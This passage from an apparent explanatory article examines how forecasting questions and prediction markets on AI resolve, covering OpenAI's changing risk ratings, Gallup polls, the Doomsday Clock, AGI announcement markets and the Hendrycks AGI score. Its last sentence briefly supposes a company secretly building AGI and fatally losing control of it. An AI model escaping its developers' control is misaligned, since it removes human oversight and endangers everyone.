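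Changes in the criteria can have the same effect. In early 2025, the stricter question required at least 75% on every subject in the set of exam questions as well as an average of 90%. The March 2026 version required only the average. This change probably had little effect on the date, because the model car and the programming test looked much harder. Dropping the model car requirement would affect the date far more. Metaculus's administrators can clarify the terms of an open question, though they try not to change its meaning much after people have forecast.

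It also matters whether a question asks about the median on one day or about when it first crosses a threshold. One of Yudkowsky's critics gave an 80% chance that the median would come forward by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move back by five. Both can happen, and both did within months. The median moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later returned to March 2038. If the median moves in small steps that are equally likely to go either way, the chance that it reaches a threshold at some point is about twice the chance that it is beyond the threshold on the last day. A trader who gives a 30% chance to a median before 2029 at the end of the year should therefore give about 60% to its falling before 2029 at any time during the year. Brief jumps caused by a few new forecasts raise the second figure further.

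Finally, the source question may resolve before the market's creator checks its median. This is a serious possibility for a market that runs for two years, since in mid-2026 the community prediction gave a 25% chance that the stricter question's criteria would be met by March 2028. Metaculus stops accepting forecasts when a question resolves, and may move the closing time back to before the answer became clear. The creator could then use the last median before closing, use the date to which the question resolved, or cancel the market. If a qualifying system was first announced in January 2028 while the last median was 2031, a market on whether the median would be before 2030 would resolve YES if the creator used the resolved date and NO if the creator used the last median. Traders need to know which rule applies before they can turn a forecast of AGI's arrival into a price.

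## Questions that resolve on OpenAI's risk ratings and the Doomsday Clock

Only OpenAI can change the risk ratings it gives its own models, whereas anyone can shift a Metaculus median slightly by entering a forecast. In late 2024, OpenAI rated its models on a scale from low to critical in four areas, and several hundred people forecast which ratings would rise by the end of 2025. In April 2025, while the questions were still open, OpenAI dropped one area, redefined two others and stopped using the two lowest levels.

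The forecasters took part in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also posted the questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The organisers recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so the group was not inclined to underrate AI.

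### What OpenAI was rating

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The survey's questions used the "pre-mitigation" rating, which describes the most dangerous version of a model that OpenAI knows how to produce, with no safeguards and with prompts or extra training tailored to the misuse. Better safeguards therefore couldn't change the answers. OpenAI rated the model again with its safeguards in place, and promised to release it only if that second rating was medium or lower.

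For each area, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating by 31 December 2025 than it had given o1-preview, a model from September 2024. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Area | Rating of o1-preview | What the next level required | Median forecast | Organisers' resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium: attackers work much faster on key tasks, for example at twice the speed | 60% | Yes |
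| CBRN | Medium | High: an expert can develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training can create a threat | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High: content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 40% | N/A |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium: the model can chain varied actions and acquire resources, or do well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase | 65% | Yes |

The steps between levels varied greatly in size. A medium rating for autonomy required little more than competent coding, but to move from medium to high for persuasion, a model had to go from being as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece to being as persuasive as someone who changes a whole country. OpenAI's sample scorecard included tests of whether a model's articles shift political opinions and whether its emails trick employees. Such tests seem unlikely to establish an effect on a national scale.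 OpenAI called its thresholds speculative.

*AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' progress report from May (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), swapped two of the starting points by mistake, giving o1-preview a low rating for CBRN and a medium one for cybersecurity. The scorecard described by The Decoder shows medium for CBRN and low for cybersecurity. Measured from a starting point of low, a medium CBRN rating would have been enough for YES, and o1-preview already had one. But each question specified the level it required, so the mistake couldn't affect the results.

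### Two quick answers and one surprise

OpenAI settled the questions on autonomy and cybersecurity within weeks of the survey's close. It rated o3-mini, a small reasoning model, medium for autonomy but still low for cybersecurity. It then rated deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, medium for cybersecurity. The organisers took that rating from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February.

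The median forecasts of 60% and 65% were on the right side, but they covered a whole year in which any new model could settle the question and none could undo it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions published findings for Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5, all from the first months of 2025. Suppose a forecaster expected five releases in the year and gave each an independent 17% chance of a medium rating. The chance of at least one would be

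1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%.

A forecast of 60% therefore implied a fair amount of doubt about any particular model. On Metaculus, ten people who answered a version of the cybersecurity question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team were more confident, at 90%. They probably forecast before the rating appeared, since the team's question on public opinion was open only from 9 to 17 February.

The CBRN rating was harder to forecast. A model could be rated high either for devising a truly new threat or for giving much help to people without expertise, and many respondents doubted that a model could do either. Epoch AI thinks they were right about new threats, but concludes that their main mistake was doubting how much a model could help people without expertise. Some respondents also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting high risks. That could have lowered their CBRN forecasts, but Epoch AI points out that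 it should have lowered their forecasts for the other areas too.

OpenAI soon gave a strong hint to people who could still update their forecasts. In the deep research system card, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold for high risk in the near future. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* that OpenAI repeated the warning in June. Yet in July the nine Metaculus forecasters had a median of only 40%.

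### OpenAI rewrites the ratings

By then the question had a different problem, because OpenAI had replaced its rules with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The three tracked categories are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and only the high and critical levels remain. OpenAI explained that low and medium "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is odd, because medium had been the highest rating a model could have after safeguards and still be released. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the clearer risk categories and others voiced concern.

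OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research. It split autonomy into three parts, tracking self-improvement and moving the other two to the same list. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

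The organisers were lucky with the timing. If OpenAI had made these changes in January, it would not have given o3-mini or deep research a medium rating, and all four questions would have been in doubt.

In May, Binksmith and colleagues planned to resolve the CBRN and persuasion questions as ambiguous. They did so for persuasion, but the final results list CBRN as Yes. Epoch AI says this is because GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, seems to have met the old definition by helping non-experts.

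There is a good case for the change of mind. Under the new rules, a model rated high for biology and chemistry can give meaningful help to people with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat. This is very close to the second route in the old definition, so a high rating in the new category nearly implies a high rating in the old one. OpenAI also runs the new tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse for safety reasons, which preserves most of the meaning of "pre-mitigation".

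But the question asked what OpenAI would *report*, and the company no longer reported a CBRN score. It could also apply the safeguards for high risk without concluding that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI did this as a precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A strict reader could say that treating a model as high risk is different from giving it a high score.

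A high biological rating is good evidence that a model has crossed the old threshold, but the lack of one wouldn't prove that it hasn't, because the model might help with a radiological weapon, which the new category doesn't cover. If a resolver therefore accepts a high biological rating as a Yes and otherwise cancels the question, the question can never resolve No. Anyone who knows this rule should forecast 100%, whatever they think of the model.

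More generally, if *y* is the chance of a Yes, *n* the chance of a No, and cancelled questions don't count, the best forecast is

*y* / (*y* + *n*).

A forecaster who expected a 40% chance of Yes, a 10% chance of No and a 50% chance of cancellation should have entered 80%, the chance of Yes if the question was not cancelled. A Metaculus figure of 40% in the months after April 2025 is hard to interpret because some people may have lowered their forecasts when they expected a cancellation, even though the scoring doesn't reward this.

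In November 2025, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page still had CBRN at 40% and persuasion at 52%, seven months after OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. Few people were forecasting, and some had probably not returned since the rules changed. By July 2026, CBRN was at 10% and persuasion at 15%. Metaculus showed no resolution for either question, although the organisers' results marked the CBRN question as a Yes.

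### Whether the forecasts were any good

The verdict on the forecasters depends on CBRN. Squared error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the median forecasts for cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy an average penalty of

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecasts did. If the organisers had kept CBRN as ambiguous, the average would have been a respectable 0.14, so the result depended mostly on one decision about a changed definition. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of such decisions, and he explained in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason.

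Three answers are too few to show that the group was biased. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, all three questions would have resolved Yes about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). A persistence forecast would have done much worse, because it would have predicted no increase in any area. Persistence suits a survey median, which may move either way, better than it suits the highest rating so far, which can only go up.

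### How much of a rating is the company's choice

OpenAI has to make several decisions before it publishes a high rating. It must first decide that its rules cover the system. Version 2 of the rules covers new models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses only internally, provided they have a plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

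Staff then have to get the model to show the dangerous ability. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may reveal more. Reaching a preset score on the automated tests suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold, but it doesn't decide the rating. The Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment", which lets it consider whether the tests are sound, and it can ask for more research. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee.

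Finally, a question can resolve on OpenAI's rating only if the company publishes it. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for major deployments but may redact or summarise them. If a dangerous model stays inside the company, the result needed to resolve a question might never become public.

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model will cross the threshold during the year, and gives a 90% chance to each of three further steps: OpenAI's tests reveal the ability, its leaders agree on a high rating, and they publish it before the deadline. The chance of a Yes by this route is

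0.80 × 0.90³ ≈ 58%.

OpenAI can also report high risk as a precaution, even though the model falls short of that level. The two effects work in opposite directions, so when a market is at 58%, the chance of dangerous capability could be well above or below that figure.

A high rating also creates more work for OpenAI, which must then secure the model and prove its safeguards before release. That gives it a reason to set a high threshold, as some of the survey's respondents suspected. But a company may also want to give a high rating to look careful or to advertise how capable its models are, much as it might by announcing that it had reached AGI. Outside checks have become more conditional. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its scorecard tests, at intervals chosen by the Safety Advisory Group or on request from OpenAI's leadership or board. Under version 2, it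 will bring in outside evaluators if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and they are available.

Cybersecurity test results can change a lot without a change in OpenAI's risk rating. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December OpenAI was still saying it expected high risk from upcoming models. A forecasting question about the rating, unlike one about the test score, would not have reflected that autumn's large increase.

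Question writers can let someone other than OpenAI decide how a question resolves. In one Manifold market, traders bet on which of OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, as defined on 19 December 2023, AI will reach first. The market's creator resolves it once they are at least 90% confident that some system, released or not, has crossed one. OpenAI's revision doesn't affect this market, but traders have to predict the judgement of a creator who can't run OpenAI's tests.

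Others have kept OpenAI as the source but specified a version of its rules. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?* uses version 2, under which a high rating means that a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. In December 2025, when only three people had traded, the price implied a 31% chance that OpenAI would report a high rating before 2027.

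AI Digest's 2026 survey has a more explicit fallback for its question about the best reported score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test that OpenAI publishes results for. According to the matching Manifold market, the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the tasks, and the question resolves as ambiguous if no results appear in 2026. A much harder version could still lower the score even as models improved.

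### How many Americans would name technology as the top problem

The 2025 survey also asked about AI's public salience, meaning how prominent it is in people's minds. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Respondents can mention several problems, and Gallup has a category for "advancement of computers/technology". Forecasters predicted the percentage of Americans whose answers would fall into that category.

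According to a Manifold market that copied this question, the answer is the average of the four most recent monthly polls at the end of 2025. If Gallup added a category for AI, the organisers would add its figure to the technology figure, or take the larger of the two if the same people might be in both. Without this rule, a surge of worry about AI could have lowered the technology figure, because answers would have moved to the new category.

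The average for the last four months of 2024 was 0.38%. The median forecast was 2%, more than three times the share of about 0.625% that Gallup found. A forecast that repeated the late-2024 average would have missed by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the median forecast missed by nearly 1.4 points.

Sampling error can't explain that miss. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people a month, so four polls give a standard error of roughly 0.12 percentage points for a share this small. The forecast was eleven standard errors too high. The rise from 0.38% to 0.625% is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, so it isn't clear that salience increased.

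Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number such as 1% or 2%, expecting some growth from a small base. Those who forecast more than 5% tended to expect alarm about jobs or AI safety. Respondents could give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and 73% of those ranges did. The smaller crowds on Metaculus came closer than the survey's median, with estimates of 1.15% on the main question and 1.24% on the Harvard group's version.

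Forecasters overestimated how many people would name AI as the biggest problem, but they may not have overestimated public concern, because someone can be very worried about AI and still tell Gallup that the biggest problem is the cost of living. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey but also guessed too high on this question, calls the measure "a bit of an awkward metric" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She would prefer to track AI's typical rank among issues, but doesn't know of a regular poll that does so.

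Polls that ask directly about AI can also give different results. Cotra expected optimists to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points at the end of 2026 in a poll like one by the analyst David Shor. Traders on Manifold gave an 86% chance of a negative balance in a YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The two forecasts may be compatible, since the polls are worded differently.

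Forecasters still expect AI's salience to rise. Gallup's figure had reached 1% in December 2025, and Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was 2%, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more. On a later Metaculus question about January 2028, the combined estimate of 96 forecasters was 11.7%. According to figures posted by one of them, that would put AI ahead of inflation (9%) and close to immigration (14%). It would also be nearly 19 times the result for 2025, so these forecasters expected a break with the trend.

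### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, sets its Doomsday Clock each January. The fewer seconds to midnight, the closer its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. The setting is a convenient resolution source because it is a single number published on schedule, with no survey answers to combine.

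The Clock stood at 100 seconds to midnight from 2020 to 2022, 90 in 2023 and 2024, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026. Of the six announcements from 2021 onwards, three kept the time unchanged and three moved it closer to midnight. Guessing "no change" every time would have missed by 2.5 seconds on average, as would guessing "one second closer". Forecasters could have beaten both rules, mainly by anticipating the ten-second move in 2023, but checking whether they did would require their closing forecasts for each announcement.

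That move had little to do with AI, as the *Bulletin* attributed it largely to the war in Ukraine. Its experts consider together the dangers from nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI. In 2025 they mentioned AI's use in military targeting and its part in spreading false information. They don't publish how many seconds each danger contributes, so a trader with excellent judgement about AI would have only a slight advantage. The *Bulletin* last moved the hand away from midnight in 2010, so only "closer" and "no change" deserve much probability for January 2027.

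## Questions that resolve when a company, experts or historians say AGI has arrived

The arrival of AGI has no official judge and no set announcement date, unlike the number the *Bulletin* announces every January, so anyone who writes a question about it has to choose a judge. Question writers have chosen OpenAI, industry experts, whoever grades a set of cognitive tests, and historians half a century from now.

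| Judge | Words that decide the question | When it resolves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)" | By the end of 2026 |
| Industry experts | Weak AGI "has indeed been achieved (and is agreed upon by industry experts)" | At the end of 2025 |
| Graders | A score above 95%, judged by the test's authors or "in a manner credibly commensurate with the original evaluations" | Separately for several years up to 2035 |
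| Historians | How many hours before its public debut "historical consensus" will place the first AGI | 50 years after AGI becomes publicly known |

### Waiting for OpenAI to announce it

The wording in the first row comes from *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), a market on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The market's rule doesn't define AGI or set a test for it. The market resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" can also count.

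Polymarket ran the same market for the two previous years. People traded $907,000 in *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, which resolved No. One account put about $31,000 on Yes in seven trades and lost all of it. In *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, the price of a Yes share fell from 27 cents early in the year to a tenth of a cent by the last trades. RyanBeck (2024) asked Metaculus users about all the big companies at once in *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025*. Their forecast had fallen to 1% by November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question No.

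For 2026, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi put the chance of an announcement at 11% to 15%, as The Information reported in late 2025. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* also resolves on an announcement, despite its title. In April 2026 its prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If OpenAI announces nothing in 2026, these prices imply a chance for 2027 of

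(26 − 15) / (100 − 15) ≈ 13%,

and about 13% again for each of the next two years. Traders evidently didn't expect an announcement to become more likely from one year to the next.

OpenAI came close to declaring that it had achieved AGI when it launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which somebody asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

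The case for No is better, though a trader holding Yes shares could argue that a company's president is an official representative and that Brockman was speaking at an official event. Brockman called a feeling reasonable, and he didn't make a formal declaration when a reporter gave him the chance. There was also no consensus among journalists about what he had said. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he thought Astra qualified. *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique* (Rakt, 2026) presented this as his personal opinion. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) said only that the launch could mark the moment, according to executives.

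Slightly different wording would have made Yes much easier to defend. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a Manifold market for the year before, required only a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman", so a personal opinion might have counted. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* also accepted statements from key executives, but only those made when the model was released. It resolved NO in August 2025.

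The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that AGI has been achieved* would resolve yes only if a government declared by 31 July 2026 that AGI existed in its own country. A French official's statement that the United States had achieved AGI would not have counted.

### The agreement with Microsoft

For years, Microsoft had rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, so an announcement that AGI had arrived could have cut it off from later technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but a contract needs a more concrete test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts that the press learned in December 2024 of one based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

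On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Polymarket opened its market for 2026 on the same day, but the market's rule doesn't mention the panel. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the claim, the market would still have resolved Yes.

The panel lasted six months, until the companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's reply in September supports that conclusion.

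The change probably makes OpenAI more likely to talk about AGI but less likely to declare formally that it has arrived. The company can now discuss AGI without starting a dispute over billions of dollars, and Siegler argues that the term, which has no agreed meaning, has become a marketing tool that companies can use freely. But a formal declaration would no longer gain OpenAI any rights. Brockman's remarks fit both effects, since he welcomed everyone to the AGI era without making such a declaration.

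One popular market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* (about 1,800 traders), did depend on the contract. Its definition of "hint at" covered steps that OpenAI had reserved for AGI, such as excluding a particular system from its licences to Microsoft. The creator wanted to include any claim that OpenAI made privately, through its lawyers, and promised not to trade because judging a hint would be subjective.

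Traders soon noticed that OpenAI might invoke the clause to escape the contract, and that the market could then resolve YES even if hardly anyone thought the system was AGI. By the time OpenAI presented its o3 model, the market's creator had deleted their account, which left the decision to Manifold's moderators. Traders wondered whether a hint in the ordinary sense would be enough. One thought that o3's result on a test called ARC-AGI might count and bought YES. Another bought YES after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI. A third complained that everyone was now betting on how a moderator would interpret what the creator had meant.

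The price fell from 33% in January 2025 to 19% in July. In October, two months before the deadline, the new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. This ruled out the market's clearest example of a hint, because OpenAI could no longer withhold a model from Microsoft just by calling it AGI.

### How false and missing announcements set the price

OpenAI could falsely announce that it has created AGI, and it could also create AGI without saying so. Two traders in the Manifold market on executives' claims disagreed about whether the announcement or the achievement mattered. One expected no announcement for years because OpenAI reportedly had to earn $100 billion first, and another answered that "they just have to claim it".

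The formula that connects a body's statement to the truth shows how both possibilities enter the price. Suppose a trader gives a 10% chance to OpenAI creating real AGI this year. If it does, the trader thinks there is a 60% chance that it will announce this before the year ends, which leaves a 40% chance of a missing announcement. If it doesn't, there is an 8% chance of a false one. These rates are invented, but the resulting price is realistic:

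0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.060 + 0.072 = 13.2%.

This probability is in the middle of the range that Polymarket and Kalshi showed for 2026, and more than half of it comes from false announcements. If OpenAI announced AGI, the trader should put the probability that the claim is true at only 0.060 / 0.132, or about 45%. If the year passed without an announcement, the probability that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI would be 0.040 / 0.868, or about 5%.

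Very different beliefs about AGI can produce the same price.

| Chance that OpenAI creates AGI this year | Chance of an announcement if it does | Chance of an announcement if it doesn't | Market price | Chance that an announcement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| 10% | 60% | 8% | 13% | 45% |
| 20% | 60% | 1.5% | 13% | 91% |

The price can also respond more to OpenAI's publicity than to its research. Starting from the middle row, doubling the chance of AGI to 20% raises the price to 18%, while doubling the rate of false announcements to 16% raises it to 20%. A trader who saw the price jump after a boastful interview would learn little about the technology.

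The 60% in this example would be far too high if the 10% referred to AGI from any company. Metaculus forecasters have given OpenAI only about a 22% chance of developing AGI first, and OpenAI is unlikely to announce another company's AGI as its own.

A question writer can exclude false announcements by requiring that AGI exist as well as be announced. *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, on Manifold, resolves YES only if somebody creates AGI and announces it publicly. In the example, a market like this about OpenAI alone would trade at 6%. Early in 2025, when Polymarket's price for an OpenAI announcement that year was 27%, the Manifold market was at 14%. A true announcement by OpenAI would have satisfied both rules, so anyone who trusted both prices should have seen at least a 13% chance that OpenAI would make a false one. This is only a rough estimate, because the two sites have different traders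 and Manifold uses its own definition of AGI. Unlike Polymarket's rule, the stricter rule requires somebody to decide whether the announced system really is AGI.

### When "industry experts" have to agree

Manifold's market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 required experts to agree but didn't specify which experts or how to ask them. Its price was 29% in March 2025, when 268 people had traded.

One trader rejected the rule because people in the industry would exaggerate what their products can do ("It's like asking the car salesmen how good the car is") and suggested a scientific test such as the Turing test instead. Another replied that the Turing test isn't well defined either and that ChatGPT had already beaten some versions of it. They added that language models were doing surprisingly well on tests while struggling in actual use, so passing a test might not be strong evidence of AGI.

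Other traders weren't sure whether the tests in Metaculus's weak AGI question applied. One bet on NO because of the test on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system. Another expected that no company would keep SAT questions out of its training data just to satisfy Metaculus. The creator, VictorLi, said the market would resolve YES "if i believe it qualifies" and if most industry experts agreed, which made these arguments less important. A trader asked what would happen if experts called a system weak AGI although it clearly couldn't finish the game, but the discussion didn't settle this.

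VictorLi expected AI to reach weak AGI in time but was betting on NO, because he doubted that experts would recognise it. His rule required two things, so the price should have been the chance that he was convinced, multiplied by the chance that most experts would agree if he was. If traders thought there was an 80% chance of convincing him, a price of 29% implied a chance of expert agreement of

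0.29 / 0.80 ≈ 36%.

The biased experts in the objection about car salesmen would therefore have made YES more likely, but this market's traders and creator worried that experts would say no. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"*, which resolves by a poll, suggested why they might. The commenter predicted that by late 2025 people would decide that the AI of the time wasn't real AGI, even though they would have called it AGI if they had seen it earlier.

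VictorLi promised to resolve the market on 1 January 2026. The evidence on that day favoured NO. No major company had claimed AGI during the year, and Metaculus's weak AGI question was still open months later. To resolve YES, the creator would have needed to show that a majority of experts agreed, without a survey to cite.

A market with a more personal rule resolved the opposite way for the same year. In *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, the creator listed tasks and promised to resolve the market when a single AI could do more than five of them without much help from clever prompts. In November 2025 the creator resolved "before 2026" as YES. The creator could trade in the market but limited their stake to less than 50 mana. They also offered to publish the AI's work if anyone asked, which made the decision easier to check than one based on an unnamed majority of experts,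 although the question was much narrower.

### A score above 95%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) tried to replace such judgements with a number. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's test results vary together. It scores ten broad abilities, excluding physical skills, out of 10 points each, so the total is a percentage.

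| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

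Each ability is made up of smaller ones. Retrieval, for example, is worth 10 points: 6 for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for accuracy. To earn points for storing memories, a model has to learn from experience, for instance by remembering an address someone mentioned earlier in the day.

Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses this score. A system has to be available to customers and score above 95%, and somebody has to announce the score within six months of the system's release. Either the framework's authors or a credible third party can be the judge. "By" means "before", so a system released in July 2027 would not count for 2027.

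Critics of the score have focused on its equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn 9 points for speed even if it cannot remember anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises averaging the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory.

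The market's high threshold avoids the worst of this problem. A system that scores zero on any one of the ten abilities can get at most 90% overall, so it can't resolve the market YES. But a system that scored zero on avoiding invented facts and was otherwise perfect would get 96%, and would count as AGI under the market's rules.

The graders' judgement is harder to deal with. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam, partly so that companies can't train their models on the questions. They expect different people to produce different scores and leave readers to decide which are reasonable. That is sensible for research, but if one grader gives a model 94% and another gives it 96%, the market's creator must choose between them. The market's description lists GPT-5's score as 58%, one point higher than in the paper.

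A system could also deserve a score above 95% and leave the market unresolved because nobody tested it in time. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the framework's website still listed only the two original scores, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a score for it must appear by early March 2027 to count. GPT-4's score would have come too late, since the paper appeared more than two years after the model.

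In December 2025, after 11 people had traded, the prices were 12% for a qualifying system before 2027, 30% before 2029 and 70% before 2035. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, was more confident. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His threshold is slightly easier to meet, since the market requires a score above 95%.

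The rule about timely scores could explain the rest of the difference for 2028. If traders accepted Khoja's 50% but saw only a 60% chance that anyone would publish a credible score within six months, a fair price would be

0.50 × 0.60 = 30%.

Khoja's forecast also matters because he belongs to the group that may grade the winning system. He has no obvious reason to cheat, but he has publicly predicted a high score soon, so he would not be a neutral judge of a model that scores 94% or 96%.

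Extending the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives a similar date to Khoja's. The score rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at that pace it would gain another 38 points and reach 95% in about September 2028. But two scores are a poor basis for a trend, and neither model earned any points for storing memories. Without progress on that, the score could not exceed 90%.

### What historians will say in 50 years

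When Brockman launched GPT-6 Astra, he suggested that future observers might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. The Metaculus question *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* resolves on that kind of retrospective judgment. Forecasters estimate how many hours historians will say passed between the first AGI coming online and its public debut.

Sixty forecasters mostly expected a company to have AGI for weeks or months before the public learned of it. Their median forecast was about 1,210 hours, or 50 days. The middle half of the distribution ran from 221 to 5,320 hours, or nine days to a little over seven months. They gave a 17% chance to more than 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months.

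Even a delay that short affects the yearly announcement markets. If OpenAI always announced AGI 50 days after creating it, and was equally likely to create it on any day of the year, the announcement would have about a 14% chance (50/365) of coming too late for that year's market.

The question depends on AGI becoming publicly known, historians still being around 50 years later, and those historians agreeing on which system was first and when it came online. The time could be disputed, since a company might date it to the end of training, the first successful test or the day an employee noticed what the system could do. If AGI develops gradually through a series of models, historians may reject the idea of a single starting hour.

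Even "publicly known" could be ambiguous. Suppose historians decide that a model released in 2025 was the first AGI, but that nobody recognised it as AGI until 2027. The resolver could date public knowledge from the model's release or from its recognition as AGI, so the same historical consensus could produce an answer of a few weeks or of two years.

Forecasters will have to wait decades for their scores. If AGI became publicly known in November 2030, the mid-2026 median for Metaculus's stricter question, historians would settle the answer in 2080. A leaked document showing exactly when a company first ran its AGI would not bring that date forward, because the question depends on what historians agree on half a century later. The forecasts will also never be scored if humanity dies out. If a company built AGI in secret and fatally lost control of it before anyone else found out, the delay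 could be very long without affecting any score.
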